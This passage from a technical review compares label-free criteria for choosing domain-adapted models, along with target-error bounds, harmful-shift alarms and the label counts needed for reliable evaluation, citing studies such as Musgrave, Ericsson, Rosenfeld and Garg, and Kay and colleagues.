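In a 2021 study, Musgrave and colleagues implemented adaptation algorithms from 20 papers and tested three label-free criteria on 11 tasks. They recorded 1.36 million combinations of score, source accuracy and target accuracy. The criteria had to choose the algorithm as well as its hyperparameters and checkpoint. The table averages the results over the 11 tasks. Oracle selection averaged about 82% accuracy on these tasks.

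| Criterion | Target accuracy, all candidates | Target accuracy after filtering by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 68.2% | 68.7% |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 3.1% | 67.5% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The filter removes every model whose source accuracy is less than 98% of that of the unadapted model, which was trained only on source data. Filtering made Deep Embedded Validation usable, but on every task soft neighbourhood density still chose a model that performed at chance level. Those models had passed the filter, so they failed only on the target, as we would expect from a criterion that favours identical outputs. Choosing the remaining model with the lowest density instead of the highest gave an average accuracy of 63.8%.

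The selection method affected accuracy more than the choice between good algorithms did. On the six tasks from Office-31, a collection of office objects in 31 classes, the best algorithm averaged 88.7% with target labels available for tuning, and a standard domain-adversarial network averaged 86.7%. Deep Embedded Validation lost about 15 points on those tasks, even with the filter.

The 2022 study built a larger and more systematic pool. It trained ten algorithms on each of 31 tasks, with 100 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and 20 saved checkpoints per run. It ran 19 of the tasks with two choices of feature layer, bringing the total to a million checkpoints. It tested 35 variants of eight criteria, not including reverse validation. The table gives the average weighted correlation for the best variant of each main criterion on 18 tasks from Office-31 and Office-Home. Office-Home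 has 65 classes of everyday objects in four picture styles.

| Criterion | Weighted correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source data | 0.87 |
| Normalised Deep Embedded Validation | 0.81 |
| ClassAMI, which compares clusters of features with predicted classes | 0.76 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.47 |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 0.30 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | −0.75 |

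Source accuracy was also the best criterion on average for six of the ten algorithms. ClassAMI was best for three and the nuclear norm for one.

Normalised Deep Embedded Validation rescales the importance weights to average exactly 1, so the correction that made the original method unstable is always zero. The rescaled weights also stay between 0 and 2, which keeps the score close to ordinary source loss and explains why it ranks models much as source accuracy does.

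The strong result for source accuracy did not carry over to DomainNet-126, a collection with 126 classes in four picture styles. Ranking by source accuracy put most checkpoints in the right order but placed the unadapted model first. For the six algorithms where source accuracy otherwise worked best, selecting by it gave almost exactly the unadapted model's accuracy on all 12 tasks. Domain-adversarial networks averaged 50.3% this way, compared with 57.2% when selected with target labels. When adapting from plain digits to digits over colour photographs, selecting by source accuracy gave 57.6% instead of 92.2%.

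Losses were smaller for some other pairs of algorithm and criterion. An algorithm that trains models to confuse fewer classes lost only 0.7 points on DomainNet-126 with ClassAMI as the criterion. Across the three larger collections, the average loss ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points when each algorithm was paired with its best criterion, which could be identified only with target labels.

### When the selected model is worse than no adaptation

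Ericsson and colleagues tested ten algorithms and 15 criteria in three settings. They split the target data into training, validation and test parts so they could measure accuracy on images that neither the algorithms nor the criteria had used. The first setting was ordinary unsupervised domain adaptation, with six algorithms, 21 source–target pairs and 200 checkpoints for each combination. The unadapted model averaged 63.5% accuracy, and oracle selection 69.9%.

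| Criterion | Average target accuracy | Weighted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted mutual information between clusters and predicted classes | 66.3% | 0.62 |
| V-measure, another comparison of clusters and predicted classes | 66.3% | 0.65 |
| Source accuracy | 65.6% | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 64.5% | 0.36 |
| Nuclear norm | 64.3% | 0.35 |
| Entropy | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5% | −0.15 |
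| Calinski–Harabasz index, which measures how separate the clusters are | 25.9% | −0.60 |

The two best criteria captured only 44% of the improvement that adaptation could have brought. Choosing checkpoints by entropy gave worse results than not adapting at all. This can easily happen because only 15% to 48% of checkpoints, depending on the algorithm, beat the unadapted model.

All of the best-performing criteria selected better models when computed on target images held out from training. This supports the earlier argument that training can improve a score without improving accuracy. However, holding out images leaves fewer for adaptation.

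In the second setting, source-free adaptation, the algorithms no longer have the source data, for example because of privacy rules. Ericsson and colleagues used Office-Home and included the unadapted model, with 56.5% accuracy, among the candidates. The models chosen by V-measure averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for oracle selection. V-measure's weighted correlation with accuracy was only 0.09, so a criterion can choose well even if it ranks the other candidates badly. The models chosen by entropy averaged 35.0% accuracy, and only 4.8% for one algorithm.

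The third setting was test-time adaptation, in which a model adapts to each batch of inputs as it arrives. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an algorithm called TENT beat the unadapted model with every selection criterion. On Office-Home, neither TENT nor the other algorithm beat it with any of the 12 criteria that work without source data. The unadapted model was again among the candidates as a safe option, with 57.0% accuracy, but the criteria did not reliably select it, and the best average result was 55.9%.

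### How often the worst candidate is chosen

Hu, Luo and colleagues counted how often each criterion chose the worst model from a pool of usually about seven candidates. The table covers tasks in which source and target had the same classes. Criteria that need source data were tested on fewer tasks because the study did not run them on DomainNet-126. The last column gives average target accuracy on Office-Home across six adaptation methods.

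| Criterion | Worst model chosen | Accuracy on Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | | 70.7% |
| EnsV, their own method | 0 of 131 | 70.4% |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 69.7% |
| Mutual information | 9 of 131 | 68.8% |
| Entropy | 15 of 131 | 68.6% |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 9 of 110 | 68.4% |
| Importance-weighted validation | 15 of 110 | 66.8% |
| Source validation | 16 of 110 | 66.3% |
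| Soft neighbourhood density | 33 of 131 | 66.0% |
| Corr-C, the class-correlation criterion | 80 of 131 | 61.1% |
| Worst possible choice | | 60.3% |

With seven candidates, random choice would pick the worst model in about 16 of 110 tasks and 19 of 131. Source validation and importance-weighted validation were therefore no better than chance at avoiding the worst model, and soft neighbourhood density was much worse. The result for Corr-C may be due to the reversed reading of its scores discussed earlier.

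The failures were more extreme in less standard settings. In source-free adaptation, entropy and mutual information each chose the worst model on 16 of 17 tasks. When the target also contained unknown classes, soft neighbourhood density chose the worst model on 11 of 12 tasks. When the target lacked some source classes, EnsV averaged 69.2%, source validation 63.5% and reverse validation 63.1%. The reverse validation result fits the weakness described in the previous section.

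EnsV's lead can be small, however. In one test with 28 candidates per task, it averaged 72.3%, compared with 72.1% for entropy and 72.9% for the best possible choice.

### Text, tables and brain recordings

Most of this evidence comes from photographs, but *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) covers 51 shifts in eight datasets of images, text, tabular data and brain recordings. It tests 20 "shallow" adaptation methods, which work on fixed features instead of training a deep network. Circular validation, another name for reverse validation, gave the highest average target accuracy for more of these methods than any other criterion.

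| Type of adaptation method | Circular validation best | Importance weighting best | Another criterion best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting source examples (7 methods) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Mapping source inputs onto the target (6) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Finding features shared by both domains (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These counts come from the paper's results table, although its text lists four wins for importance weighting instead of five. The paper also tested seven deep methods on images and brain recordings, leaving out circular validation, and MixVal was best for four of them.

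Across all shallow methods and datasets, the correlation between score and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting and 0.34 for MixVal. It was at most 0.06 for entropy, Deep Embedded Validation and soft neighbourhood density. These correlations pool all the datasets, so part of the 0.71 may reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, which don't help a developer with only one dataset. Even a model with a circular validation score close to 1 could have a target accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%.

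Choosing models without target labels instead of with them lowered accuracy by up to 10% for some methods. With the best criterion for each method, 13 of the 20 shallow methods had a better average rank than no adaptation, and the other seven ranked worse. The most dependable methods applied simple linear transformations. The best of these averaged 71% accuracy over the eight datasets, compared with 65% without adaptation, but about half of that gain came from one text dataset, where accuracy rose from 59% to 82%. None of the seven deep methods improved on an unadapted network for brain recordings, and three lowered accuracy from 54% to about 41%.

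### Choosing the algorithm as well as its settings

A hospital has to choose an algorithm before it can tune one. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) studied both choices together in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. Five of their tasks involved detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and two involved detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each task had nine algorithms with 150 checkpoints each, so the criterion was used to select from 1,350 candidates.

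Their method adds a step before a comparison like EnsV's. It first uses each of 13 existing criteria to pick one checkpoint per algorithm. It then averages the predictions of these checkpoints and chooses the candidate that agrees most with the average, giving each class equal weight.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven tasks, with both classes counting equally.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
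|---|---|
| Target labels | 90.8% |
| Two-step agreement, their own method | 84.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all checkpoints | 83.0% |
| Normalised Deep Embedded Validation, the best single criterion | 81.5% |
| Source validation | 80.7% |
| Mutual information | 79.8% |
| ClassAMI | 79.7% |

The new method reduced the gap to oracle selection from 9.3 to 6.4 points. Half of that improvement came from comparing each candidate with the pool average, which requires no other criteria.

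The gap of 6.4 points probably overstates what better selection could gain, because oracle scores are partly due to chance, especially when test sets are small. One brain-scan dataset has only 85 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, or about 17 in each test fold. One more correct answer among those 17 raises the accuracy by about three points.

### Why the rankings conflict

The studies conflict most clearly on source accuracy for Office-Home. It was the best criterion in the 2022 study by Musgrave and colleagues but seventh of nine in the study by Hu, Luo and colleagues. Differences in the candidate pools can explain much of this. Suppose half the candidates have collapsed and the other half work reasonably well. A criterion that separates the two halves perfectly but orders each half at random has an expected rank correlation of 0.75 across the whole pool and zero among the working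 models.

Musgrave and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, so their pools contained many bad models that could be identified by their source accuracy. Hu, Luo and colleagues compared a few fully trained models, whose source accuracies probably differed less. Their pool had no collapsed models, which helped soft neighbourhood density. The models it chose on Office-31 averaged 84.0% accuracy, second only to those chosen by EnsV.

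Results also depend on how a criterion is implemented. In the 2022 study, ClassAMI had an average weighted correlation of 0.76 when it clustered source and target features together, but −0.21 when it used target features alone. Two studies of nominally the same criterion can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Some researchers also tested criteria of their own. The 2022 study's three best pairs of algorithm and criterion all used ClassAMI, which that study introduced. EnsV and the two-step agreement method likewise came first in the papers that proposed them. These results can still be right, but results from other groups are more informative because the inventors of a method choose the pools, datasets and variants for its first test. ClassAMI did well in the comparison by Ericsson and colleagues, where it appears as adjusted mutual information, but it did worse than source validation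 on the medical images. On those same images, agreement with the average of all checkpoints, which is the idea behind EnsV, beat every individual criterion.

### Findings that hold across the studies

Soft neighbourhood density and entropy are each unsafe as the only selection criterion. Each led to very poor choices in at least two of the studies, and neither tracked accuracy in *SKADA-Bench*. Filtering models by source accuracy prevents some of these failures, but it misses models that collapse only on the target.

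Criteria that compare a model's target predictions with other evidence have generally done better than those that use only the model's own predictions. That evidence can be source labels (reverse validation), feature clusters (V-measure), or the predictions of other candidate models (EnsV). One exception is the nuclear norm, which uses only the model's own predictions but was the best criterion on DomainNet-126.

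The smallest reported losses are also harder to achieve in practice than they appear, because each study used target labels to identify the best criterion, and sometimes the best variant of it or algorithm to pair it with. A developer with a new dataset has to make those choices without target labels, and the best criterion on one dataset has often not been the best on another.

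## What can be certified without labels, and what do a few labels add?

Without target labels, a developer can certify a low target error only by rejecting many targets or by making an assumption about the labels that nobody can check. The best-tested bound for deep networks held on about 99% of shifts, but it overstated the error by 15 points on average and failed much more often when training had matched the domains. Labels for 100 randomly chosen target examples are often enough to select a model within one or two points of the best candidate.

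### Algorithms that may reject a target

A criterion that always selects a model will select a bad one on some targets. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore let the algorithm refuse. It receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions:

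1. Soundness: with probability at least $1-\delta$, it does not accept and return a classifier whose target error exceeds $\varepsilon$.
2. Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The basic version assumes that one classifier from a known class, such as all linear classifiers, labels both domains perfectly. It assumes nothing about the target inputs, because the algorithm can reject any difficult target.

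One kind of test considers all the classifiers that fit the source almost perfectly. It counts the target inputs on which these classifiers disagree, and rejects the target if there are too many. In the earlier example with two clusters on a plane, the horizontal and vertical classifiers both fit the source but disagree on every target point, so the test rejects the target.

A second kind compares moments, meaning averages of products of up to $k$ features. If the source and target moments differ, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same in both domains when enough moments match. For function classes that low-degree polynomials approximate closely from above and below, a good fit on the source is therefore also a good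 fit on the target.

Klivans and colleagues give algorithms for several classes, where $d$ is the number of features:

| Class of classifiers | Required source distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the boundary through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes bell curves), equal spread in every direction | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Linear, if one classifier is perfect on both domains | Standard bell curve | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
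| Decision trees with $s$ nodes | Uniform over lists of $d$ yes-or-no features | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

### What λ hides, and the distance from deep networks

If no classifier in the class is perfect on both domains, the guarantee weakens to a target error of $O(\lambda)+\varepsilon$, where λ is the lowest combined source and target error of any classifier in the class. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of this order. An algorithm based on the older divergence bounds achieves $2\lambda+\varepsilon$, though known versions take exponential time. If λ is 5%, this algorithm could accept a classifier with a target error of 10% plus ε.

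The test cannot reveal λ. Suppose the source and target inputs have the same distribution, but every target label is flipped. By completeness, the algorithm will almost certainly accept, and the classifier it returns will be wrong on nearly every target input. The guarantee still holds because λ is 100%.

Photographs follow none of the distributions in the table, and the computation would be too large anyway. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so matching all moments up to degree four would require comparing about 3.7 trillion averages. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that efficient algorithms need some assumption about the source distribution, even for linear classifiers. Some classes also become harder to learn when the algorithm must certify the result. For monotone functions of $d$ yes-or-no features, ordinary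 learning takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt d$, while Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning takes time exponential in $d$.

Later work covers more classes. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) adds quadratic threshold functions, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient algorithms for regression, including simple neural networks. Completeness is a weak requirement, since an algorithm can meet it while rejecting every target that differs at all from the source. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives algorithms that are also guaranteed to accept small shifts.

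### A bound from a model trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of a network that the developer has already trained. The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is their disagreement rate on the target minus their disagreement rate on the source:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr_{x\sim p_T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim p_S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]$$

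A classifier's error is its disagreement rate with the true labels $y^*$, so $R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$. The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with $h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target. In effect, the critic is an attempt to construct the worst plausible labelling of the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

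$$R_T(h)\;\le\;\hat R_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

if the true labels have no larger discrepancy with $h$ than the critic has. Suppose a model has a source error of 10%, and its critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 27% of target inputs. With 5,000 held-out inputs from each domain and 99% confidence, the bound is 10 + 25 + 4.8, or about 40%.

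This bound is usually tighter than the divergence bound described earlier, which allows for the worst pair of classifiers in a whole class. Here, one classifier in the pair is the model being evaluated, and the other, the critic, is a linear classifier on the network's features or raw class scores.

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. Its advantage is that a developer can reason about when it is likely to fail. The clearest case is domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart, so a critic that uses those features can't disagree with the classifier much more on target data than on source data. In the earlier example where matching the domains swapped the classes, the features have identical distributions. Every critic that uses them therefore has a discrepancy of zero, and the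 bound without its sampling term is 0% even though the true error is 100%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, aiming for 99% confidence. In the table, an estimate is safe if the true error did not exceed it. The average gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Safe, other training | Average gap | Safe, domain-adversarial training | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 | 1.7% | 10.8 |
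| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 | 18.3% | 8.1 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on class scores | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

The confidence methods estimate the error itself, so an unbiased one would be safe about half the time. They are safe much less often, which shows that they usually underestimate the error. Rosenfeld and Garg also added safety margins to these estimates, fitting the margins on all but one dataset and testing them on the remaining one. The adjusted estimates fell somewhat short of the intended safety level and had larger average gaps than the critic's bound.

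Some of the bound's looseness comes from small samples. Some targets had only 68 images, which makes the sampling term alone at least 18 points. A loose bound also limits model selection. In the two-cluster example, each candidate is a perfect critic of the other, so both get a bound of 100%, although one may have no errors.

The bound can also fail because the critic is badly trained. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, the training loss Rosenfeld and Garg used can favour the wrong critic even with unlimited data. With ten classes, the problem affects inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. The critic should disagree with the model on these inputs, but agreeing gives it a lower loss. This makes the measured discrepancy, and therefore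 the bound, too small.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalises only the probability the critic gives to the model's predicted class. It gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than it should have at high confidence levels. This may be partly because the combinations included domain-adversarial networks.

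### Alarms for harmful shifts

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) use the same idea to detect harmful shift in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They train new classifiers to fit the labelled source data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small batch of target inputs. They then do the same with a batch of fresh source inputs and compare the two disagreement rates. The test flags harmful shift if the rate is much higher on the target inputs.

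The training loss weights each target input by $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of target inputs in the batch. With ten target inputs, disagreeing with the model on all of them counts 10/11 as much as one correct source prediction, so fitting the source always takes priority.

The method assumes covariate shift. Under its supporting theorem, a sufficiently higher disagreement rate on fresh target inputs implies that the input distribution has changed. The theorem does not establish that the change is harmful, nor does it cover the practical test, which measures disagreement on the same inputs used to train the new classifiers. In the example with two clusters, the method would raise an alarm for both candidates, including one that is perfect on the target.

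The method's main strength is detecting shift in small batches. Marchant and colleagues tested it on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With ten target records, the test scored a shifted batch higher than an unshifted one 82% of the time, or 91% with their corrected loss. With 50 records, both versions exceeded 99%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm for labelled data that compares confidence limits on the source and target errors. If the upper limit on the source error is 11% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower limit on the average target error so far exceeds 16%. The lower limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, and the alarm requires no assumption about the kind of shift. The label-free version in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* assumes that its estimated errors still rise when the true errors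 do. This assumption can fail when the label probabilities change, because an estimator trained only on source labels cannot detect that change.

### What target labels cost

A random sample of labelled target inputs avoids these assumptions. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one model's error to within $t$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes at most

$$n=\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

labels. For 5 points and 95% confidence, this is 738.

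Comparing two models can take more or fewer labels than this, depending on which inputs the developer labels. Only the inputs on which the models disagree affect the comparison, and the developer can identify them without labels. If the models disagree on 20% of inputs, the developer needs to estimate the average difference on those inputs only to within 25 points, because multiplying by 20% reduces the uncertainty in the overall difference to 5 points.

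| Quantity, to within 5 points at 95% confidence | Labels by Hoeffding's inequality | Labels by the usual large-sample approximation |
|---|---|---|
| One model's error | 738 | at most 385 |
| Difference between two models, random inputs | 2,952 | at most 308 |
| Difference between two models, disagreements only | 119 | at most 62 |

Labelling only the disagreements requires a fifth as many labels under the approximation, which accounts for the difference being zero on the other 80% of inputs. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for these zeros, so it overstates the reduction as 25-fold.

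Finding out only which model is better can take even fewer labels. In the two-group example, the target errors are 22.5% and 13.5%. With two classes, the better model is right on 72.5% of the examples where the models disagree. If the developer labels 30 of these examples at random and picks the model that is right more often, the chance of picking the worse one is at most 5%. However, these labels do not show how good the chosen model is.

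One random sample can be used to evaluate every candidate in a pool. By the same inequality, 2,180 labels are enough to estimate the errors of 1,350 candidates, all to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The candidate with the lowest estimated error is then at most 10 points worse than the best one, and usually much closer.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, extend this idea to many candidates and choose one input at a time. Their method, CODA, works as follows:

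1. Form a consensus label for each target input from all the candidates' predicted probabilities, as EnsV does.
2. Compare each candidate with the consensus to get a first estimate of how often it confuses each class with each other class. Blend this with a default assumption that every candidate is right half the time within each class.
3. Compute the probability that each candidate is the best.
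4. Ask an expert to label the input that should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most.
5. Update the estimates with the true label and return to step 3.

The confusion estimates follow Dawid and Skene's model of observers, and expert labels gradually correct them. Shared mistakes therefore distort the initial estimates but don't necessarily determine which model is finally chosen.

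Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks with more than 3,500 models. CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half the tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. When they added up the accuracy lost after each of the first 100 labels, CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks but did worse than random labelling on four.

The worst failure was on CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical. After 50 labels, the model CODA chose was 0.4 points below the best one, but after 100 labels its choice was 56 points below. CODA had switched to a model that always gives the same answer, because it overestimated how balanced the classes were.

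Random labelling was a strong alternative. Across the 26 tasks, the model selected after 100 random labels averaged 1.2 points below the best model. CODA's averaged 0.5 points below on the 25 tasks other than CoLA.

The first three steps need no labels, so they can also be used on their own as a selection criterion. The table compares the options on the 12 DomainNet-126 tasks, each with 200 candidates.

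| Selection method | Average accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| CODA's starting point, no labels | 1.1 |
| 100 random labels | 1.3 |
| EnsV | 2.0 |
| Source validation | 2.4 |
| Entropy | 4.4 |
| Nuclear norm | 4.9 |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 17.5 |

Kay and colleagues write that they chose the model with the smallest nuclear norm, although larger values are supposed to indicate better models, so that row may understate how well the criterion works.

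On these tasks, consensus alone was as good as 100 random labels. On the other 14 tasks, it lost an average of 4.5 points, compared with 1.0 for the random labels. It lost 11.3 points on the tumour images of Camelyon17 and 14.8 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Kay and colleagues count 20 tasks on which the consensus starting point matched or beat earlier label-free methods. Their results table shows 17, including nine on which it tied with EnsV, the only rival tested.

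### Adding predictions to a small labelled sample

Labels for disagreements help to choose a model, but a clinic also needs to know the chosen model's error. Prediction-powered inference makes such an estimate more precise by combining a few labels with another model's predictions on many unlabelled inputs. For a target error, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\hat R_{\text{lab}}+\omega\,\big(\hat R^{f}_{\text{all}}-\hat R^{f}_{\text{lab}}\big)$$

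Here $\hat R_{\text{lab}}$ is the error on the labelled inputs. The other two terms are the errors on all inputs and on the labelled ones, computed using the predictions of a judge model $f$ as the correct answers.

Suppose a clinic labels 200 of 10,000 target scans and finds that its model is wrong on 15% of those 200. According to the judge, the model is wrong on 12% of the labelled scans and 14% of all scans, so the labelled sample seems to contain too few difficult scans. With ω equal to 1, the corrected estimate of the model's error rate is 17%.

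The judge can be biased. If it underestimates every error rate by three points, subtracting one term from the other cancels the bias. The developer chooses ω from the data, and its value will be near zero if the judge is poor. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) prove in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* that, with enough data, the estimate is then at least as precise as one from the labels alone. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with the model's true mistakes, the 200 labels give about as much precision as 385 labels would without the judge. The model's own predicted classes are useless as a judge because they always agree with the model and so never identify a mistake.

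Zou and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift, where the labelled and unlabelled inputs have different distributions. To estimate a quantity for the unlabelled population, they weight each labelled input by the odds that an input of its kind is unlabelled. These odds are the importance weights described earlier, up to a constant factor. The extension assumes that, among inputs of the same kind, whether an input has a label doesn't depend on what the label is, and that every kind of input has some chance of being labelled and some chance of being unlabelled. The labelling probabilities must also be known or well estimated.

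The first assumption is doubtful when the labels come from another hospital. It holds by design when the developer uses only the inputs to choose which target examples to label. For example, a clinic could label a random 10% of the scans on which two models disagree and a random 1% of the rest, then weight the two groups by 10 and 100. The same labels would help to compare the models and to estimate their errors. The method also works for a model's true and false positive rates, which matter more than overall error when a disease is rare.

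### Guarantees for every class

The 738 labels for one model's error are enough however many classes there are. A guarantee for every class separately is much more expensive. Han and colleagues study prediction sets that must include the correct label at a required rate within each class. For $K$ classes, each with its own threshold for including a label, estimating all the thresholds to within ε takes a number of labels that grows in proportion to

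$$\frac{K\log K}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

if the developer fixes the number of labels for each class in advance. Going from 10 to 100 classes therefore takes 20 times as many labels, and halving ε takes four times as many. Han and colleagues prove that no procedure of this kind can do better, apart from a constant factor.

They also calculate how many labels are needed before the guarantee is useful. For 60 classes, a required rate of 90% and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With fewer, it has to include some class in every prediction set. In a test on recognising 60 human actions, 79 labels per class gave prediction sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration, which lacks the guarantee, on the same target labels. With 149 per class, they were still 2.25 times as large.

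Calibrating on too few target labels can be worse than using none and calibrating on source labels. With 19 target labels per class, ordinary calibration on the target achieved 75.7% coverage on the worst tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for calibration on source labels. Target calibration needed about 42 labels per class to do better than source calibration.

Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed, because the developer does not know which inputs belong to them. If a class makes up 1% of the target, finding 74 examples takes about 7,400 random labels. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues collected 31,395 random labels, an average of 91 per class, which is the minimum each class needs when there are that many. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the classes still had too few labels for a useful threshold.
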